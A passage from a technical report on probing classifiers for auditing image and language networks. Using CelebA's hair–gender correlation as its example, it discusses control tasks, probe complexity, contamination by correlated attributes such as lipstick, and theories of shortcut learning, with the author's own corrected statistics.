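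The equivalent for CelebA would be to flip a coin for each celebrity and use the result to label all of that person's photographs. But if the data is split by person, the probe isn't trained on the coin flips of anyone in the test set, so its control score will be close to chance however powerful it is. The split therefore removes the danger that selectivity measures. The control is still an easy way to check the split, because a score clearly above chance suggests that some people are in both the training and test sets.

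A control is more informative if it preserves a known confounder. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning will work when inserted into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. An auditor of the hair-colour network could shuffle the gender labels among photographs with the same hair colour. Hair colour would remain as informative about gender as before, and the control score would show how well a probe can do using hair colour alone.

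One shuffle isn't enough, since a single control score may be unusually high or low. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten permutations across three trained models, and moves the labels of whole sequences together so that related examples stay related. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the smallest possible p-value with $B$ random controls as $1/(B+1)$, so a significance test needs at least 20 controls to get below 0.05.

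Control task results can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had looked highly selective in other tests scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's explanation is that using random tags doesn't guarantee that the representation is irrelevant to the control task. A representation that makes each word easy to identify helps with that task too, so a high control score can't be attributed to the probe alone.

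### How powerful should the probe be?

Hewitt and Liang worry that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. A high score might then be due more to the probe than to the network. Researchers who share this worry prefer simple probes.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view. They argue that a probe estimates the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the representation $Z$. If $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute and $H_q(A \mid Z)$ is the expected cross-entropy of a probe $q$, then

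$$I(A;Z) \;\ge\; H(A) - H_q(A \mid Z).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information the representation $Z$ contains about the attribute. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one available. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the attribute or the probe "just learned the task", because a probe can't predict the attribute from information that $Z$ lacks. There is also no reason, on this view, to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

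Their next step makes high scores much less interesting. The network computes $Z$ from the input $X$, and processing can't add information, so

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;X).$$

If different inputs always produce different representations, one can in principle recover the input from its representation, so the representation contains as much information about an attribute as the input does. A perfect probe of BERT would therefore measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, and would give the same result for any other network that preserved the sentence. Likewise, a perfect gender probe on a face network would only confirm how well photographs reveal gender. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how *easily* a probe can extract the information, but they don't propose a way to measure this.

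Even if ease of extraction matters, it depends on what is doing the extracting. Description length measures ease by the data and effort a chosen probe needs. Immer and colleagues instead use the data to select the probe, with a Bayesian score that rewards good predictions and penalises needless complexity. They found that BERT sometimes needed a nonlinear probe, and that even linear probes could be too complex for some tasks. This is a fair way to compare representations, but the selected probe may be able to compute things the network's own head can't.

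*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation, which seems to be the most useful choice for an audit. The paper applies this to BERT's attention heads, which weigh the words of a sentence against one another. A probe built like an attention head could extract 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's grammatical structure, while a more restricted probe extracted only 23. An overly simple probe can therefore underestimate what a component could use. But none of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled the grammatical structure, so even a probe of the right form measures only what a component *could* use.

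On this principle, the probe should be linear if the model's head is linear. Suppose a representation has two numbers, which have the same sign for men, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs for women, (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four cases equally common. A nonlinear probe can identify gender perfectly, but every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUROC of 0.5, so a linear head could not use them to rank men above women. The nonlinear probe's score would correctly measure the gender information in the representation but overstate how much of it this head could use.

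A nonlinear probe is still worth running as a check. In *What shapes feature representations?*, nonlinear probes had only a small advantage over linear ones. A large advantage would suggest that gender is present in a form that the current head can't easily read but a deeper replacement might. Similarly, *Excess Separability* points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the attribute isn't linearly decodable at that layer. That is nearly all an auditor needs to know if a linear head reads the layer, but much less than they need if nonlinear processing follows.

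### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a probe score:

- the network, the layer and pooling, and any rescaling of the representation;
- the source of the attribute labels and their known errors;
- the number of people and photographs in the probe's training and test sets, with the counts for each combination of label and attribute;
- how the split keeps people apart, and whether the backbone trained on any of the same photographs;
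- the type of probe, its regularisation, and how the auditor chose both;
- the score and its metric and, for compression, the block boundaries;
- the number of probe seeds and of separately trained backbones, with a margin of error calculated over people;
- the label-only baseline and the baselines in the table above, in the same metric as the score, or a reason for leaving one out;
- the claim that the score is meant to support, such as "a linear head could read gender from this layer".

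## When one attribute's probe reads another attribute's signal

A probe can pass every check in the previous section and still get its score from something other than the attribute it is named after. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that in CelebA, women make up 99% of the people wearing lipstick and 96% of those wearing earrings. A probe that had learned to recognise lipstick would therefore score well on gender, and vice versa, so the scores alone can't show which attribute a probe has learned.

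### Why a probe uses features it does not need

A gender probe will gain from using lipstick if it can't recognise gender well enough from the rest of the face. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may put weight on correlated features even when the attribute's own features are enough to classify every training example correctly.

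Suppose a representation consists of attribute features $z_a$ and label features $z_y$, which in the running case are gender features and hair features. A linear probe predicts $a$, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. The probe's *margin* is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example, and the examples at that distance are its *margin points*. Kumar and colleagues assume that training finds the probe with the largest margin. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this solution if the classes are separable and training runs long enough. Lemma 3.1 has three further conditions:

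- The backbone is frozen, the representation is centred on zero, and $z_a$ and $z_y$ occupy separate coordinates.
- Some weighting of $z_a$ alone classifies every training example correctly.
- At the margin points of the best probe that uses only $z_a$, some weighting $u$ of the label features also gets the attribute right.

The conclusion is that the largest-margin probe on the whole representation gives non-zero weight to $z_y$.

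The proof tilts the gender-only probe slightly towards hair. Let $w$ be the weights of the gender-only probe and let $u$ have length 1. Tilting by an angle $\theta$ gives the score

$$s_\theta(z) = \cos\theta\,(w\cdot z_a) + \|w\|\sin\theta\,(u\cdot z_y).$$

The weights keep the same length, so the scores still measure distance from the boundary on the same scale. For each margin point, the cosine reduces this distance in proportion to $\theta^2$ and the sine increases it in proportion to $\theta$, so the distance grows when the tilt is small. All other examples started further out, and a small enough tilt keeps them beyond the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the gender-only probe.

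Four invented people show how large the effect can be.

| Person | Hair feature $h$ | Gender feature $g$ | Gender-only probe: $g$ | Tilted probe: $(h+g)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Dark-haired woman | −1 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Dark-haired man | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Blond man | 1 | −3 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both probes classify everyone correctly. The tilted probe weights hair as heavily as gender, but training selects it because its margin is 1.41, compared with 1 for the gender-only probe. If a new blond man has a gender feature of −0.5, the gender-only probe classifies him correctly, but the tilted probe gives him a score of 0.35 and classifies him as a woman.

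In the example, the woman nearest the boundary is blond and the man nearest it has dark hair. CelebA may not satisfy this condition. Dark-haired women outnumber blond women there by about three to one, so the woman nearest the boundary may well have dark hair, as the man does, and the lemma might not apply. The lemma is best read as a proof that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a clean probe, not as a prediction about every dataset. The same proof, with hair and gender swapped, applies to the network's own head, which may put weight on gender features even when the hair features are sufficient.

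### Probes that succeed without the attribute

Kumar and colleagues also tested probes on representations that should not contain the attribute. In one experiment, a network had to recognise whether a short text contained number words, and the attribute was the length of the text. They trained the network only on texts of one length, so length could not help with the task. They then trained probes to predict length, using datasets in which length and the task label agreed to different degrees.

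When length and label agreed in half of the examples, which makes the label useless for guessing length, the probe's accuracy was about 50%. Its accuracy rose as the agreement increased, although the kind of representation stayed the same. The same pattern appeared with RoBERTa, a language model, on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". In a third case, the representation did contain the attribute's features, and the probe scored about 94.5% without any correlation. Its score still rose as the correlation increased, so contamination can also exaggerate a genuine result.

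The evidence that the attribute was absent comes mainly from the 50% score, but a linear probe produced that score and could miss information in a form it can't use. Still, the rise can be explained without hidden information, because a probe that perfectly recovers only the label will predict the attribute correctly as often as the label and the attribute agree.

In CelebA, the label-only baseline rules out hair colour as the explanation for a Male score of 93.2%. Other attributes correlated with Male, such as lipstick and beards, are much more plausible explanations.

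*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tried to measure how well a probe could perform using correlates alone. The study used a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For each object, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 photographs that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary photographs without the object.

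The second probe was trained without any examples of the object, yet it detected the real object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' weights also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction). For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

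In another experiment, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random scenes without the object. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. For cars, it had apparently learned to respond to roads and vegetation as well as the vehicle.

These results probably overstate the problem for a careful audit. The probes had only 100 training photographs, no regularisation, and far more input features than examples. Accuracy on the random backgrounds improved with more training data and with averaging each feature map over the picture. Some false positives may also have shared real parts or textures with the object, which would mean the second probe wasn't detecting only correlates. Pasting an object onto a random scene can also cause a network to make errors for other reasons. Even so, an ordinary probe's 81% score clearly doesn't show that it has isolated the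 object.

### The same problem in averages

Some methods skip the classifier and subtract the average representation of men from that of women. The difference is supposed to be the network's "gender direction". It can be contaminated in a particularly simple way. As Deng and colleagues point out, the average for gender $s$ is a mixture of the averages for each hair class $c$:

$$\mu(s) = \sum_c P(c \mid s)\,\mu(c,s).$$

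Suppose that men and women with the same hair colour have identical average representations. The overall averages still differ, because 24.2% of the women in CelebA's training set are blond and only 2.0% of the men:

$$\mu(\text{woman}) - \mu(\text{man}) = 0.222\,\bigl[\mu(\text{blond}) - \mu(\text{other})\bigr].$$

The supposed gender direction is then exactly the hair-colour direction. If the toy network from the first section had only its hair feature $h$, with values of 0.8 and −1.5, women would still average 0.51 higher than men.

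Deng and colleagues saw the consequences in a measure they devised, which for two classes is roughly the squared cosine between the gender direction and the hair direction. A value of 1 means that the directions coincide, and their network with ordinary training scored 0.40. A higher value does not necessarily mean that hair and gender are more entangled. When they trained networks to remove gender differences within each hair class, the measure could rise towards 1, because as those differences disappeared, the difference in hair colour became nearly all that remained of the "gender direction".

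Rare counterexamples also have little effect on an average. If 99 of 100 horse photographs contain grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that ordinary classifier probes improved with more data, while probes based on averages did not.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a *within-class probe*, which the auditor trains and tests only on people with the same label. Among people who are not blond, for example, the hair label is constant and can't help the probe. An auditor using averages can do the equivalent by subtracting $\mu(c,\text{man})$ from $\mu(c,\text{woman})$ within one hair class. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for editing image representations, does this for the bird dataset. It compares land birds over land with land birds over water because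 random sampling in its preliminary experiments had produced "background" directions that followed the type of bird.

Kumar and colleagues turn the within-class probe into a test of the ordinary one. They compare the two probes' accuracy on the groups that break the correlation, here blond men and dark-haired women:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the ordinary probe}}{\text{accuracy of the within-class probe}}\,\right|.$$

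If the ordinary probe classifies 63% of these people correctly and the within-class probe classifies 90% correctly, the score is 0.30. A score of zero would mean the ordinary probe does no worse than the within-class probe where hair colour is misleading.

Within-class probes have problems of their own:

- **Small groups.** In the bird dataset only 56 training photographs show water birds over land. CelebA's test set has 2,660 blond people, of whom 180 are men, so always answering "woman" is right 93.2% of the time. An auditor should use balanced accuracy or AUROC and expect a wide margin of error.
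- **Coarse labels.** "Not blond" covers several hair colours. Women make up 69% of the brown-haired people in CelebA, 48% of the black-haired and 15% of the grey-haired, so hair colour still carries information about gender inside this class.
- **Other correlates.** Holding the hair label constant does nothing about lipstick, earrings or beards.

Another remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Predicting gender from the hair label alone is then 50% accurate. This uses both hair classes and produces a single probe, but CelebA has only 1,387 blond men, which limits a fully balanced training set to 5,548 of its 162,770 photographs. Repeating the photographs of blond men avoids discarding the others but adds no new faces. Balancing also doesn't rule out the problem in Lemma 3.1, which depends on the examples nearest the boundary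 rather than the size of each group. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, though, the probes trained without a correlation gave the expected 50%.

Auditors can also subtract the label-only baseline from the probe's score. This takes little effort and works well enough when the gap is large, as with 93.2% for Male, but it can mislead when the gap is small. Suppose a representation contains no information about hair but has a weak gender cue that gives the probe 61% balanced accuracy. The label-only baseline is also 61%, so the difference is zero, even though all of the probe's success came from gender.

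*Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a better comparison. One probe receives the baseline information $B$ (here the hair label) with zeros in place of the representation $Z$, and another receives both. With $H$ for the cross-entropy that each type of probe achieves, the two methods measure

$$\underbrace{H(A\mid B) - H(A\mid Z)}_{\text{subtraction}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{H(A\mid B) - H(A\mid B,Z)}_{\text{conditional probing}}.$$

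Both probes in the conditional version already have the hair label, so repeating it in the representation doesn't improve the result. In the example above, the weak gender cue would now count toward the result. The method controls only for what the auditor puts into $B$, so a representation that distinguishes shades of hair can still add information that a yes-or-no label lacks.

All these remedies require the auditor to know the correlated attribute and have annotations for it. They also require photographs of people who break the correlation. These are rare for lipstick, since only about 1% of the 76,437 training photographs with lipstick show men. Balancing all 39 other CelebA attributes at once is infeasible.

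### Twelve attributes ordered by their correlation with gender

Contamination is especially relevant to practice (b), which compares many attributes' probe scores with their correlations with gender. Deng and colleagues probed the hair-colour network with ordinary training and five other kinds trained with methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Each result is an average over three trained networks.

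The near-zero rank correlation of 0.12 with ordinary training was the highest of the six, and the lowest was −0.01.

These figures use raw accuracy, which depends on how common each attribute is, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. A simple correction measures how much of the possible improvement on guessing the probe achieves:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority rate}}{1 - \text{majority rate}},$$

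where the majority rate is the accuracy from always giving the more common answer. Zero means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect. The table applies this to the network with ordinary training, using the test-set counts in *SwordBench*. The last column is this author's own calculation, which neither paper reports.

| Attribute | Correlation with Male (absolute) | Probe accuracy | Majority rate | Corrected score (own calculation) |
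|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow eyes | 0.013 | 85.3% | 85.1% | 0.01 |
| Blurry | 0.026 | 95.5% | 94.9% | 0.11 |
| Straight hair | 0.063 | 81.2% | 79.0% | 0.10 |
| Pale skin | 0.076 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 0.05 |
| Mouth open | 0.100 | 74.7% | 50.5% | 0.49 |
| Brown hair | 0.109 | 85.7% | 82.0% | 0.20 |
| Black hair | 0.111 | 85.5% | 72.8% | 0.47 |
| Attractive | 0.302 | 78.1% | 50.4% | 0.56 |
| Young | 0.440 | 83.9% | 75.7% | 0.34 |
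| Heavy make-up | 0.681 | 86.5% | 59.5% | 0.67 |
| Lipstick | 0.789 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 0.77 |
| Male | 1.000 | 93.2% | 61.4% | 0.82 |

After the correction, the rank correlation rises from 0.12 to 0.90, or to 0.87 if Male is left out. The same correction gives a rank correlation of about 0.9 for each of the other five kinds of network.

The attributes most closely tied to gender in this list also tend to be fairly common, and the corrected score still tends to be higher for common attributes, so these results don't show that gender organises 90% of anything. The score's rank correlation with the share of people in the attribute's smaller group is 0.83. With that share held constant, the score still has a partial rank correlation of 0.85 with the attribute's correlation with Male. Prevalence therefore doesn't seem to explain everything, but twelve hand-picked attributes aren't enough to be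 sure.

The remaining bias towards common attributes comes from the cut-off. For a rare attribute, a probe trained for raw accuracy can do well by almost always answering "no", even if it ranks people usefully. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) shows this with networks trained directly on CelebA's attributes. One network missed 68% of people with narrow eyes and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. After rebalancing, it missed 25% but wrongly flagged 17% of the others. In CelebA's test proportions, rebalancing would raise balanced accuracy from 65% to 79%. But it would lower raw accuracy from about 88% to 82%, below the 85% for always answering "no". The corrected score of 0.01 for narrow eyes therefore doesn't show that the representation lacks the attribute. AUROC would be a better basis for comparing all twelve attributes.

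Contamination is another reason to be cautious about the high scores, because a probe can score well by reading a correlated attribute. Guessing from gender alone that women wear lipstick and men don't would be right for about 90% of the test photographs, slightly more than the lipstick probe's 89.2%. The lipstick probe could therefore be reading only gender. The Male probe is wrong on 6.8% of photographs. If the lipstick probe made the same gender errors, nearly half of them would have to fall on the tenth of people who break the lipstick pattern for it to reach 89.2%. This is plausible, since the Male probe may well be more likely to classify a woman without lipstick as male.

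For heavy make-up, the same guess would be right only about 79% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the probe, so the probe must be using something besides the annotated gender, possibly lipstick. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between lipstick and heavy make-up, which is higher than either attribute's correlation with Male.

### Pulling men and women together during training

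Deng and colleagues also changed the networks and probed them again, which is more informative than one set of scores. They added a penalty on the distance between the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\|\mu(c,\text{man}) - \mu(c,\text{woman})\|^2}{d}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of hair classes (two), $d$ is the number of entries in the representation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the comparison stays within a hair class, the network isn't penalised for representing hair colour.

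The network calculates these averages from small batches of training photographs. At CelebA's proportions, a batch of 128 contains about one blond man, and only about three batches in ten contain two or more. When a batch has fewer than two, the method uses a stored average from earlier batches, which may be out of date. The current average for blond women can still move towards this stored average.

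With ordinary training, the penalty reduced the measured distance from 0.090 to 0.001, but the Male probe still scored 80.0%. One reason is that the penalty measures distance but ignores how much individuals vary. If men and women differ by only 0.1 on some feature, but people of the same gender typically vary by 0.05, a cut-off halfway between the averages classifies about 84% of them correctly. The two distributions can also differ in other ways when their averages are equal, and averages that match on training photographs may not match on new ones.

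The next table shows the results for the other probes. The last column, also calculated for this report, gives the share of each probe's advantage over the majority rate that disappeared in the network with ordinary training.

| Attribute | Accuracy with ordinary training | With the penalty added | Change across all six kinds of network, in points | Share of advantage lost (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
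| Narrow eyes | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0.0 to −0.2 | almost no advantage to lose |
| Straight hair | 81.2% | 79.7% | −0.9 to −2.0 | 68% |
| Mouth open | 74.7% | 75.4% | +0.7 to −13.2 | none |
| Black hair | 85.5% | 82.8% | −2.8 to −9.9 | 21% |
| Attractive | 78.1% | 72.6% | −4.6 to −13.2 | 20% |
| Young | 83.9% | 81.2% | −2.7 to −7.2 | 33% |
| Heavy make-up | 86.5% | 76.7% | −7.3 to −20.8 | 36% |
| Lipstick | 89.2% | 76.6% | −8.2 to −29.6 | 34% |
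| Male | 93.2% | 80.0% | −6.9 to −29.2 | 41% |

The formula for mixed averages helps explain why lipstick and make-up fell along with Male. About 80% of the women in the training set wear lipstick, compared with about 1% of the men, so whatever lipstick adds to a representation appears almost entirely in the women's average. To bring the two averages together, training has to weaken the lipstick signal or offset it. The gap between women and men is about 66 percentage points for heavy make-up but only about one point for narrow eyes, so the penalty should do little to change how the network represents narrow eyes.

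The fall in both scores could mean that the lipstick probe was reading gender, or that the "gender" in the representation consisted partly of lipstick. Serianni and colleagues found independent evidence of a shared signal, since the attention map for lipstick was closer to the map for Male than any other attribute's was. That evidence also fits both explanations. One possible test would be to train and test a lipstick probe only on women, where gender can't help. If it did little better than guessing, the original probe had probably been reading gender.

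Simple selective removal doesn't explain the results for several attributes. The probe for an open mouth, which is only weakly correlated with Male, lost 13.2 points in networks trained with DebiAN, a method that searches for unknown biases and tries to unlearn them. The black-hair probe lost 9.9 points in networks trained with DFR, which retrains the head on balanced data, and ended at 73.1%, almost exactly the majority rate. Young has a higher correlation with Male than Attractive does, but its probe accuracy fell less in all six comparisons.

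Probe accuracy for hair shades may have fallen because the shades differ by gender within the "not blond" class. Brown-haired people are mostly women and grey-haired people mostly men, so blurring the shades is one way to make the averages more similar. The open-mouth result is harder to explain. Results from networks trained with LfF, which emphasises examples that a deliberately biased companion network gets wrong, suggest that the penalty removes information more generally. With the penalty, these networks' probes for Male, narrow eyes, straight hair, pale skin and brown hair all scored within about 0.2 points of the majority rate.

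A small fall in raw accuracy can also be a large loss relative to guessing. With ordinary training, the probe for straight hair fell by only 1.5 points, but it had started 2.2 points above guessing, so it lost about two-thirds of that margin, a larger share than Male lost. The same base rates distort Deng and colleagues' rank correlation after the penalty. For ordinary training it was −0.53, which seemed to show that the attributes most closely tied to gender had become the hardest to predict. Correcting for prevalence changes it to 0.76.

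## When the two measurements together predict reliance

Even a clean probe score shows only that a network could use gender. But several research groups have had some success predicting which features a network will use by combining measures of how easily the network can extract each feature and how strongly that feature correlates with the label in the training data.

### Relative extractability and counterexamples

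Lovering and colleagues wanted to explain why BERT seemed to rely on word overlap when a better cue was available. After training to classify whether one sentence follows from another, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. Word overlap is the weaker cue, since 10% of the training examples that had it did not have the label "follows".

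Their explanation compares a target feature $t$, which fully determines the label, with a spurious feature $s$, which usually accompanies it. They measure how hard each is to extract by its description length (MDL), and take the ratio:

$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}, \qquad \text{s-only rate} = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature. The s-only rate is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target, each of which is a counterexample to the shortcut. The researchers hypothesize that the harder the target is to extract relative to the spurious feature, the more counterexamples a network needs before it stops using the shortcut. They measure reliance by counting the network's errors on new s-only examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

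The researchers first tested this with a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of these sequences with counterexamples.

| Target feature | MDL of spurious feature (thousands of bits) | MDL of target (thousands of bits) | Ratio |
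|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

A counterexample rate of 0.1% (200 sequences) was enough to eliminate the errors when the target was the presence of a 1. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. The test is rather extreme because one target was very easy and the other three were hundreds of times harder. For the two hardest targets, the probe needed more than the 200,000 bits it takes to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels uncompressed, so it did worse than no probe. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks.

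The language experiments cover the intermediate cases better. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using three rules of English grammar, such as the rule that a verb must agree with its subject. The spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words. Together, these gave 20 datasets of 2,000 sentences, each with its own ratio. For each dataset, the researchers found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which a model solved the task almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99). They then calculated the rank correlation between that rate and extractability. The first four models in the table are pretrained language models, and the last is a recurrent network that starts from ready-made word vectors.

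| Model | Ratio | Spurious feature alone | Target feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The correlations with the ratio are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, meaning that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was relatively easy to extract. The GloVe result is harder to interpret because that network could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even in isolation.

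For RoBERTa, the spurious feature's description length alone predicted the outcome about as well as the ratio did (middle column), probably because of how the datasets were built. For BERT, description lengths ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits for the spurious features but only from 93 to 443 for the targets, so most of the variation in the ratio came from the spurious feature. An auditor who has probed only for gender, and doesn't know how difficult the target is, has no reason to expect the same result.

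Another result counts against inferring reliance from extractability and label correlation alone. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned the target even though the spurious feature was perfectly correlated with the label in training. The models could extract the spurious feature, but their answers did not appear to depend on it.

Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before the model learned the task, and they let all the model's weights change while it learned to detect each feature. Ordinary probing keeps those weights fixed. Their measure is therefore closer to how quickly the model could learn to detect $s$ than to how well a frozen representation can predict $s$. They say they have not established that extractability causes use.

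The s-only rate in CelebA depends on how the shortcut is defined. If the shortcut is "a woman's face means blond hair", the counterexamples are the 71,629 women with non-blond hair, 44% of the training set. If it is "a man's face means non-blond hair", they are the 1,387 blond men, less than 1%. Lovering and colleagues did not have to choose between two such counts, because their training sets contained no examples of the target without the spurious feature. The known failures of CelebA networks are on blond men, which suggests that the smaller count is the relevant one.

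### When an available feature beats a more predictive one

Hermann and colleagues varied the features themselves, which gives better evidence about causes. In their synthetic data, each example has a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. Each is a random number with variance 1 and a mean of $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, so a larger $\mu$ makes the feature more predictive. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

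$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut feature larger in the input, and so more available, without changing how well it predicts the label.

The measure of reliance compared how closely each network's answers followed each feature across 900 combinations of the two, then subtracted the reliance of the statistically best classifier. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was relatively small in linear networks, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

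The theory explains how the two properties trade off. It approximates a very wide two-layer network by its *neural tangent kernel*, a function that describes how learning from one example changes the network's output on another. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the availabilities of two features, a linear network's sensitivity to them doesn't depend on availability at all. For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

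$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

The network therefore relies more on whichever feature has the larger product of availability and $\mu$. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. By this formula, the network relies more on the 85% feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the 90% feature. A feature that is right 60% of the time would have to be about five times as available as the 90% feature.

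These thresholds shouldn't be applied to real networks. The proof assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. It also gives the direction of the preference but little information about its size, since the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

The image experiments show the same pattern in more realistic networks. A ResNet-18 learned to classify pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more predictive. On composite bird pictures, the researchers made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing its colour. Accuracy rose on pictures where the bird and background did not match. Changes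 to the background also mattered when the researchers trained only a linear head on a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50, so using a linear head does not prevent the effect.

They also tested on CelebA, though with "Attractive" as the label and "Smiling" as the suspected feature. As the correlation between the two rose in the training data, accuracy on faces that didn't fit the correlation fell much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Correlation alone therefore didn't explain how much the network used smiling.

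### Correlation can make a feature more available

So far, availability and correlation have been separate quantities. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that they are connected. They measure the availability of a set of labels $g$ by how well it aligns with the neural tangent kernel $K$ on the training examples:

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F}.$$

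A high value means that gradient descent can fit those labels quickly. The kernel depends on which examples are in the training set, so changing the proportions of the groups can change a feature's availability. Lim and colleagues prove that a linear network tends to learn directions faster when they are associated with larger groups. Their experiment on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner tested the effect of patch size instead. A larger patch was a more available shortcut, but its correlation with the label stayed the same.

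Larger groups can keep their influence after training has finished. Suppose that the average inputs of the groups point in perpendicular directions and have length 1, and that individuals vary around their group's average with variance $\sigma^2$. In the best linear solution under squared error, a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data has the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}.$$

If two classes are equally common and a shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, each common group is 47.5% of the data and each rare group is 2.5%. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the weights are 0.32 for a common group and 0.024 for a rare one, so a common group has about thirteen times the influence. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, and group size hardly matters. Imbalance is harmful when people within a group differ a lot, as they do in photographs of faces.

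The evidence from real photographs is weaker. For CelebA, Lim and colleagues compared the true hair label with a "shortcut label" that counts only blond women as blond, and found the shortcut label more available in a ResNet-18. But they had chosen it by looking at what trained networks predicted for each group, so it was bound to resemble something these networks learn easily. It also mixes hair with gender, so the comparison doesn't measure the availability of gender itself. On the bird pictures, the average difference in availability was only 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045 across five runs. Lim and colleagues add that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

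If the theory is right, a high probe score and a high label correlation are not independent pieces of evidence. A strong correlation between gender and the label can make gender more available during training, which may raise the probe score.

Other work suggests that reliance doesn't rise linearly with correlation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, a simple spurious feature eventually suppresses a more complex genuine one when the correlation is at its maximum. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), methods for reducing shortcut use didn't help substantially on handwritten digits until more than 85% of the training examples with the shortcut had the associated label. At 95%, most methods raised AUROC by about 5 to 10 points. The pattern was less regular on chest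 X-rays.

### One strength number for each feature

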